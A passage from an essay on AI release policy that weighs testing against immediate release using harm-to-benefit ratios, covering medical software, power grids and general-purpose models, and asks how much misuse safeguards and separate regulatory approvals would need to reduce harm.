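But harm has to be noticeable as well as limited. Suppose the X-ray software made radiologists slightly worse at spotting one disease, and nobody noticed for five years. The total harm would then equal 20 years' benefit instead of 4, and at a 10 percent risk, testing first would be better. Immediate release is better at that risk only if people would notice the flaw within about three years. Faster release of medical software therefore requires someone to collect the results.

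For ratios between 11 and 1,233, the choice still depends on whose estimate is right. Software that helps run a power grid might fall in this range, since a failure could do great damage without being a global catastrophe. A sandbox is most useful for such systems if a small trial can reveal a flaw without causing most of the harm.

### When one model serves many uses

It is hard to sort systems by use when the same model can answer questions about symptoms, help run a power grid and assist someone planning a cyberattack. Choi and colleagues point out that the range of possible uses is unusually broad and that developers understand little about how their models work. A flaw in a widely used model could also disrupt hospitals, banks and government agencies at once. The total damage could then be greater than if each had failed separately, because a hospital that loses its software cannot send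 patients to a neighbour that has lost the same software.

Adding up the benefits of many uses strengthens the case for release only a little. Suppose a general-purpose model with a D/S of 2,000 could also do ten jobs as valuable and as safe as reading X-rays, and these supplied nearly all its benefits. The ratio would fall to about 200. At a risk of 1 percent, that would justify releasing the model only after a clean test. At 10 percent, it would not justify release at all. The calculation should also leave out any benefit that narrower software could provide, since people can get it without the larger danger.

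Another approach is to block the dangerous uses while allowing the others. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse certain requests, check who its customers are and watch for misuse. To justify immediate release when D/S is 2,000, these safeguards would have to reduce the possible harm by 38 percent if the risk is 0.1 percent, by 94 percent if it is 1 percent, and by 99.4 percent if it is 10 percent. People who disagree about the risk would then disagree about how good the safeguards have to be, but evaluators can at least test how good they are by trying to get around them.

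A regulator could make two separate decisions. It could allow general access to a model only if the safeguards are good enough for its most dangerous use. It could then judge each product built on the model by that product's own benefits and harms, so a hospital could use diagnostic software built on a model that the public cannot yet use freely. This works only while the developer controls access. Once people can download the model and remove its safeguards, approving it for diagnosis in effect approves it for everything else it can do.
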